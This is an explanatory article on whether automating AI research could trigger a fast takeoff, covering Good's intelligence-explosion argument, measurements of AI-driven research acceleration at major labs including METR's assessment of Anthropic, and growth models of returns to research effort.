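# Would automating AI research cause a fast takeoff? Feedback, bottlenecks and politics

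## What a fast takeoff is and how AI research is done

A fast takeoff is a period in which AI makes years of progress, counted at the earlier pace, within months or less. The idea is decades old. It became a practical question when AI companies began handing the work of building new AI systems to the systems they already had. The company behind ChatGPT now aims to "safely build an automated AI researcher", in the words of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call a fast takeoff an intelligence explosion, and contrast it with the rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years. (Some economists and forecasters define takeoff by the growth of the world economy instead, which is a different test.)

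### How AI research is done

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. For a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, the work starts with ideas, such as a change to the design of the neural network or a new source of training text. Researchers try the ideas out in small experiments and keep the ones that look likely to work at full size. The network then learns to predict text in the main training run, which can take three months or more at the leading companies. Afterwards the developers train the model further, for instance on problems with checkable answers, and write the software around it that lets it use tools. After testing the result, they can use it inside the company, which is called internal deployment, whether or not they later release it.

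*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking what to try next. The distinction matters because by then Claude could match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was still much worse than them at choosing goals.

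Most of the computing power, or compute, used in AI research goes into trying things out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. A company that automates its researchers therefore still needs chips for their experiments.

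Progress comes from more compute and better software. Developers get more compute by spending more on chips or by using better chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of GPT-3, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, while GPT-3 could write working code. Software here means nearly everything apart from the hardware, including the network's design, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished model. Some software advances let a new system do an old job with less compute, and others let it do something new. The two kinds overlap, because a developer who needs half as much compute to train a model can use the saved compute to train a bigger one.

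Effective compute combines both sources by multiplying training compute by software efficiency, which doubles whenever developers need half as much compute to reach the same level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They also cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the efficiency of the main training stage has tripled each year. Together, those rates imply that effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. Anthropic similarly described software discoveries as "compute multipliers" that stack on top of one another, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in November 2026 (Willison, 2026).

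Multiplying the two factors assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, and this assumption matters for takeoff. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many algorithms help more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which algorithms help only as far as there is training compute to exploit them, so a new algorithm soon stops adding anything until more chips arrive. Effective compute also misses much of what makes a system useful. ChatGPT was a version of an existing model with a conversational manner and a convenient interface, and nobody has a good way to express those improvements as a multiple of compute.

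Software gets most of the attention in this debate because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A software-driven takeoff comes from better algorithms, data and methods alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need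 ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote this line often leave out the condition. Good also expected the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines to be short. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because even if a machine can design a better one, the successor may be only slightly better or take a long time to build. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good's argument implicitly relies on repetition, with a first AI creating a second and the second a third. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, the second builds one 5% better, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but their capability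 levels off about 21% above the first machine's.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers stated in 2010, in a passage collected in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026): increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether they do is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good in economic terms. The explosion may never come if ideas get harder to find or if a scarce input limits the feedback loop.

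The modern argument rests on a weaker assumption than Good's in one respect. It requires full automation, the point at which AI can do every task in AI R&D at least as well as the human staff, but not a machine that outperforms everyone at everything.

### Recursive self-improvement

Most people now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, popularised in the 2000s. But they mean different things by it, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described in a July 2026 note. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, apply the term to any feedback from AI's capabilities to its further improvement. The researcher Nathan Lambert uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Favaro and Clark use it only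 for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement has been happening for a long time, and not only in AI. For example, engineers use better computer chips to run the tools with which they design even better ones. In the strictest sense, it had not happened by June 2026, as Anthropic wrote. But a month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the term for signs, reported by Anthropic, that AI was helping to speed up AI R&D. Clark has since distinguished a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in AI labs' productivity, from a "maximalist" one, in which AI autonomously designs its successor.

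Whether AI does research autonomously is a separate question from whether progress accelerates. AI systems might run the whole research process by themselves and still improve more slowly every year, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the systems get better. Progress might also speed up year after year at a company whose staff still choose every research direction. The loop doesn't need a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres together, and that a growing share of AI participation does not demonstrate a sustained process. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues dropped the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, which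 seems better.

### A speed-up, an acceleration and a singularity

Suppose AI triples the pace of AI progress but never raises it further. That one-time speed-up may be very valuable, but it doesn't compound.

In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace of progress keeps rising even though nobody adds chips or staff, because each better system brings the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that lasts for a while and then stops a growth spurt, and show how easily one arises. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that process to almost nothing, the other process still needs as much as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. A low ceiling on improvement has a similar effect. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of the efficiency that the chip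 allows, AI can at most double its speed.

A mathematical singularity is much more extreme than a fast takeoff, because it requires a quantity to reach infinity by a definite date. If the first doubling of AI's abilities takes twelve months and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling every twelve months, never reaches infinity. Ord shows that growth can also fall between these two cases, eventually outrunning every exponential yet staying finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity, since some limit would intervene and the equations would stop describing the world. The objection that infinite intelligence is impossible therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since a thousandfold rise in AI's abilities within months would be one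 even if growth then flattened.

Chan and colleagues hold that a software-driven fast takeoff requires self-sustaining acceleration. By arithmetic alone, however, a large enough single jump in the pace of progress would also produce one, because at ten times the old pace a year's progress takes about five weeks. Nor does self-sustaining acceleration guarantee one. If each doubling took 99% as long as the last, progress would be accelerating, but after ten doublings the pace would have risen by only about a tenth.

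### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case for a fast takeoff runs as follows.

1. AI takes over the research work. AI systems come to do all the tasks in AI R&D, including the choice of what to work on.
2. This speeds up progress. AI itself improves faster, which is more than its developers getting through more work.
3. The gains outpace the growing difficulty of research. Each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement demands.
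4. No other input binds. Chips, data, leftover human tasks and unavoidable waiting do not hold the pace down.
5. The process goes far before it ends. It covers years' worth of progress at the old pace before it reaches a limit.
6. Nobody stops it. Companies, governments and the public let it run.

The first premise can be partly true. In one of the futures Anthropic describes, people still set research directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest, and the gains still compound. But most of the models assume full automation, which is the simplest case to reason about.

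Chan and colleagues support the second premise with a calculation. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. On a set of AI R&D tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be off by about tenfold in either direction. They assume that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and they leave open whether that many AI systems sharing one company's chips could all find something useful to do.

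People often shorten the argument to the claim that once AI can do AI research, a fast takeoff follows. That claim assumes the first premise and combines the other five. If, purely for illustration, each of those five has an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance of a fast takeoff after full automation is only 33%. This calculation is somewhat too strict, since a very large jump under premise 2 could make up for a failure of premise 3. But it shows why a person can be confident that AI will automate its own research and still doubt that a fast takeoff will follow.

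Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against the loop. The first, diminishing returns, threatens premise 3. Fields from agriculture to drug development have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. The other three concern premise 4. Research needs compute for experiments and data for training, and the supply of either may grow too slowly. Some tasks may prove hard to automate and hold up everything that depends on them. Some processes, especially long training runs, take time. Chan and colleagues think that automation could overcome all four frictions, but they describe their evidence as preliminary, sometimes mixed and sometimes indirect. They have no direct evidence either way on slow processes.

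These frictions are all technical, and the list does not cover premise 6. Forethought forecasts only what happens "by default", with companies pursuing their short-term interests and no social factor slowing them down. Cunningham and colleagues think that political and social barriers could halt an acceleration that was otherwise technically possible.

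## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The first two premises, that AI takes over the research work and that AI then improves faster, are partly open to measurement. Companies now publish many figures about both, and people often cite a figure for one thing as if it measured another. Four quantities are worth keeping apart:

- the share of code that AI writes;
- the share of research that AI does under only high-level supervision, meaning that a person sets the goal and checks the result but does not step in along the way;
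- labour uplift, or how many times faster research staff work because of AI;
- acceleration, or the pace of AI progress divided by its pace in a stated earlier period.

A company can score high on one of these measures and low on another. If AI writes 90% of the code but people tell it what to write at every step, AI does little research unsupervised. If staff work four times faster but wait just as long for chips to run their experiments, AI may improve only slightly faster.

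### Code and unsupervised work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

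Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. People also have to review all this code, and that has become a bottleneck.

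In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June their total running time had been less than the staff's working time. An hour of an agent's time need not be worth an hour of a researcher's, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those the agents completed successfully still involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

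Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported newer OpenAI figures from November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but their success varied widely by type of work. They completed 79% of checks on training runs and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Agents can also carry out a whole project if people set it up well. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of compute, and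 designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and much of AI research has no comparable score. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

### Labour uplift

Labour uplift is harder to measure because nobody can observe how much the same people would have done without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly. An uplift of four means that the company would do equally well if it lost its AI tools but its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and coding.

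Staff surveys measure uplift more loosely. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research thought a fourfold uplift in the strict sense was very unlikely.

There are good reasons to think such answers are too high. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants said that AI made them work a median of three times faster but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Finishing a minor task ten times faster, for example, adds little value. METR had expected the reported gains in speed to overstate the gains in value, and it tentatively doubted the size of both. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff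 survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR started from the eightfold rise in code rather than from self-reports. Writing code is only part of research, so research output need not have risen eightfold. Kwa still calculated that coding agents alone gave a more than twofold uplift under every standard economic model considered, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If Claude writes wordier code than people do, that twofold lower bound falls. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

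By October 2026, Anthropic staff put the uplift from their best internal model at about twelve on average. They answered informal Slack polls by clicking on emojis, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The March figure was four, but the two polls differed too much in method to show that uplift had tripled in seven months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with a team equal to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied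 free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

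The published part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each model's score against time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

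The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore cannot rule out that Anthropic had barely accelerated. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

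METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff saw "signs of life".

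Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which the public must also take largely on trust. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

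Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public report of August 2026, the company called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. METR also read a confidential version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of slightly under two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low. From one of the indicators in that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that public estimates rose from at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment to about 1.7 and then 1.9 once METR added the newest internal models. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose models of AI progress many others use, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

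The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Automation must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that mid-July's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

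### Other explanations for the jump

A doubling in pace after October 2025 does not by itself show that AI caused it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points to an earlier jump of about the same size. The best scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. Nobody credited coding agents for that jump, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024 but showed a similar one a year later, with a roughly steady pace before and after. Anthropic may therefore have got the gains from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

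This objection is strong against the published evidence. It would explain why Anthropic's earlier progress was relatively slow, which METR lists as a reason its estimate could be too high. It would also explain a lasting rise in pace, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR in effect replies that, in its judgement, other factors mattered more in late 2025 and AI mattered more a year later, but Anthropic redacted the grounds for that judgement.

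Anthropic's move to a larger family of models, Mythos, could account for another part. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. METR's data on newer unreleased models are evidence against a jump without a steeper slope.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes that AI caused 80% of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also use compute, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli estimates that this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.7 times with a share of 80%,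 and to about 1.45 times with a share of half.

A software-driven takeoff by definition has to proceed without more chips, so gains from extra spending shouldn't be credited to AI when assessing one, even if AI caused the spending. Crediting AI for those gains may be fair in a company's history.

### Cotra's calculation from progress to uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates a speedup of about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

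The first step is to separate software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates in doublings per year add up. At the rates from the previous section, training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, or 2 to 2.3 doublings, and software efficiency triples, or about 1.6 doublings, for a total of 3.6 to 3.9 doublings a year. To double this total while training compute grows as before, software has to supply 5.2 to 5.5 doublings a year, about 3.3 to 3.5 times its old rate. Cotra uses a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

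The second step separates research labour from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combines them with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics. The pace of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives a labour uplift of four to nine.

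The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra reasons, the uplift must have risen above the original four to nine, to "maybe" ten. Cotra pictures every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than ten times the staff, since a team of ten does not get ten times as much done. (Cotra goes on to extrapolate to superintelligence within a year, which is a separate argument about how the gains compound.)

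The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to different starting figures from METR's assessment, in the simple case where software and training compute previously contributed equally to progress.

| Overall acceleration | Acceleration of software progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
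| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's range of plausible accelerations therefore allows an uplift from under three to 25, even before the third step. The relative weight of labour matters almost as much. Greenblatt's model uses 0.55 instead of 0.5, which lowers the uplift from nine to about seven. A weight of one third would raise it to 27.

Tadepalli's point about compute applies here too. If Anthropic's researchers had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given them, the estimate falls from nine to 4.5. The calculation also assumes that a doubled slope on AECI means effective compute is growing twice as fast. That would be wrong if, for example, a better method of reinforcement learning raised benchmark scores with an unusually small increase in effective compute.

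Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak support, because the polls were loose and the calculation can range widely. The claim that the uplift is larger than the acceleration is much safer than the specific number, since it must hold as long as researchers' labour is only one of several inputs and AI works by speeding up that labour. Staff could therefore report a threefold speed-up in a survey when AI progress is only a third faster.

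### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code by October 2026, but the company's internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

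A few weeks later, in an interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is not backed by a measurement, so it carries less weight than the October figures. The two statements are compatible, though, because if research keeps getting harder, AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its old pace.

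OpenAI's evidence suggests the opposite. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting unseen text after the main training run and before any further training. The text was OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used this record to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

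Late reasoning training cannot explain this striking break, because developers do that training after the main run. But a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that AI progress sped up sevenfold, since nobody knows how much a given drop in loss improves ability. The curve also doesn't show the cause, because more chips, better data or a method that people discovered would speed up the fall just as AI's own research would. The record makes it more likely that other developers besides Anthropic have sped up, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

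### Naam's sceptical case

In September 2026, before most of this evidence came out, the futurist and author Ramez Naam argued against a runaway loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026). He agreed that AI already helps to improve itself and expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But on the data then available, he calculated that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

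Naam argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks, which favour tasks with clear answers, and that large gains in activity, such as more code and more experiments, produce much smaller gains in progress. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress at the old pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to keep up that pace. Naam saw no signs that progress was accelerating, but warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change this conclusion.

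Naam's claim about acceleration has held up worst. METR's estimate for Anthropic and the record of OpenAI's loss both suggest that progress sped up during the year in which he saw no sign of it, though outsiders could hardly have known this in September. Google DeepMind's index, however, stayed steady, much as Naam would have predicted.

After OpenAI and Google published more internal data, Naam returned to the subject in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the length of task that AI agents can handle in real work with the length that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. By Naam's estimate, that is 133 times the length agents could handle inside OpenAI and 177 times the length inside Google, or about twelve and nine minutes respectively.

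The contrast with the 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone shows how much the required reliability matters. An agent that succeeds about half the time on an afternoon's work can save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher checks the result, but it cannot yet replace the researcher. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence against the view that full automation has almost arrived, but weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up research. Critics have suggested to Naam that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic has not released comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible.

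The estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself is harder to settle. The pace could have doubled even if that estimate is right, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's 2025 analysis, examines the parts of the loop separately in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI added far more research labour than Davidson had expected, and the extra labour raised the pace without running into an early shortage of compute. This is evidence against a very weak loop. Davidson still thinks the loop might or might not sustain itself once AI does all the research, since a shortage of compute may slow progress later and much depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder.

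## Whether better AI can outpace harder research problems

The third premise is that each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the standard evidence for these diminishing returns and documents them in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Forethought notes a similar pattern in the whole economy, where the number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant.

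Rising research difficulty does not by itself rule out a fast takeoff. Chip research got harder too, yet Forethought estimates that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though that figure may be somewhat high. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would expand the AI research workforce by the same factor within months or years.

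Forethought uses a toy model to illustrate when better AI outpaces harder research problems. Identical AI researchers run on a fixed stock of chips, and each writes one paper a month. The chips can run only one researcher at first, but two papers later the software is efficient enough to run two. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. The workforce doubles each time, but the work triples, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third just over one, so progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if the work exactly doubles each time.

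### The growth equation

Most models of the feedback loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. In the version for AI, A stands for software efficiency and C for the compute that runs AI researchers. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so the amount of AI labour is C times A. After full automation, software efficiency grows as follows:

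dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the gain in software efficiency per unit of time, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but if λ is 0.6, they get only about one and a half times as much done. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of software efficiency reduces the percentage gain from the same research effort by about a quarter.

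Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, g, which is the pace of progress:

g = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

With the stock of chips fixed, only the last factor changes. As software improves, the extra AI labour multiplies the pace of progress by A^λ, while the growing difficulty of research divides it by A^β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If nothing else limits it, progress keeps speeding up when r is above 1, holds steady when r equals 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

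Researchers can also use the ratio to estimate r from human research, before AI does all the work. If research effort grows steadily and the pace of progress stays constant, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty. This happens when software efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so that each doubling of cumulative effort brings r doublings of software efficiency. For example, if software efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

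Not all papers define r the same way. Ord uses it for 1+λ−β, the whole exponent on A in the original equation. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 under either definition, but the values generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

### How quickly the pace rises

The ratio decides whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β decides how quickly. Since the pace is proportional to A^(λ−β) and A grows at rate g, the pace itself grows at rate (λ−β)g. It follows that 1/g falls by λ−β every year. For the pace to rise k-fold, 1/g has to fall to 1/k of its starting value, which takes this many years:

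(1−1/k) / ((λ−β)g)

Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g starts at 1.1, which means that software efficiency triples every year, as it has recently. A tenfold rise in pace then takes 0.9/(0.2 × 1.1), or about 4.1 years. Full automation might also raise the pace at once, because it adds so many researchers. If it quadruples the pace first, g starts at 4.4 and a further tenfold rise takes about one year. During that year, software efficiency improves 100,000-fold, which would have taken more than ten years at the old pace.

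The table compares three cases that all have an r of 1.5.

| λ | β | Tenfold rise from the old pace | Further tenfold rise after a fourfold jump | Improvement in software during the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.2 years | 2.0 years | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.1 years | 1.0 year | 100,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 years | 0.5 years | about 320-fold |

An estimate of r alone is therefore a poor guide to speed. The last column matters too, because software on a fixed stock of chips cannot improve without limit. It is easy to imagine a 320-fold improvement, since the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by more than that in seven years, but hard to imagine a 10 billion-fold one. If λ is only slightly larger than β, progress may reach that limit long before its pace has risen tenfold.

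### When r is below 1

Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, so r is about 0.67, and automation again quadruples the pace at the start. The pace now falls as software improves. It halves after about 1.1 years and returns to its old level after 3.4 years. The first year still brings almost three years of progress at the old pace. If automation had raised the pace tenfold instead of fourfold, the first year would bring more than five years of such progress.

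Forethought works through a similar case, with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought roughly estimates that the most powerful AI systems were already improving about this fast in early 2025, from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. In this case, though, the improvement would happen with no new chips, and with AI that could already do all the research.

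An r below 1 rules out a self-sustaining acceleration but not a short burst of very fast progress. For the first year or so, the size of the initial jump can matter as much as r.

### Estimates of r

In March 2025, Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them by the research organisation Epoch AI, that compare growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought got about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs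 and computer science degrees. It advised particular caution about that figure.

Forethought then raised its estimate because these figures leave out two sources of progress: improvements developers make after the main training run, and new systems' ability to do things that old ones could not do at any price. Accounting for each might double r. Forethought's best guess was 1 to 4, which it cut to 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. So even a careful estimate by a group that takes the idea of a fast takeoff seriously included values both above and below 1.

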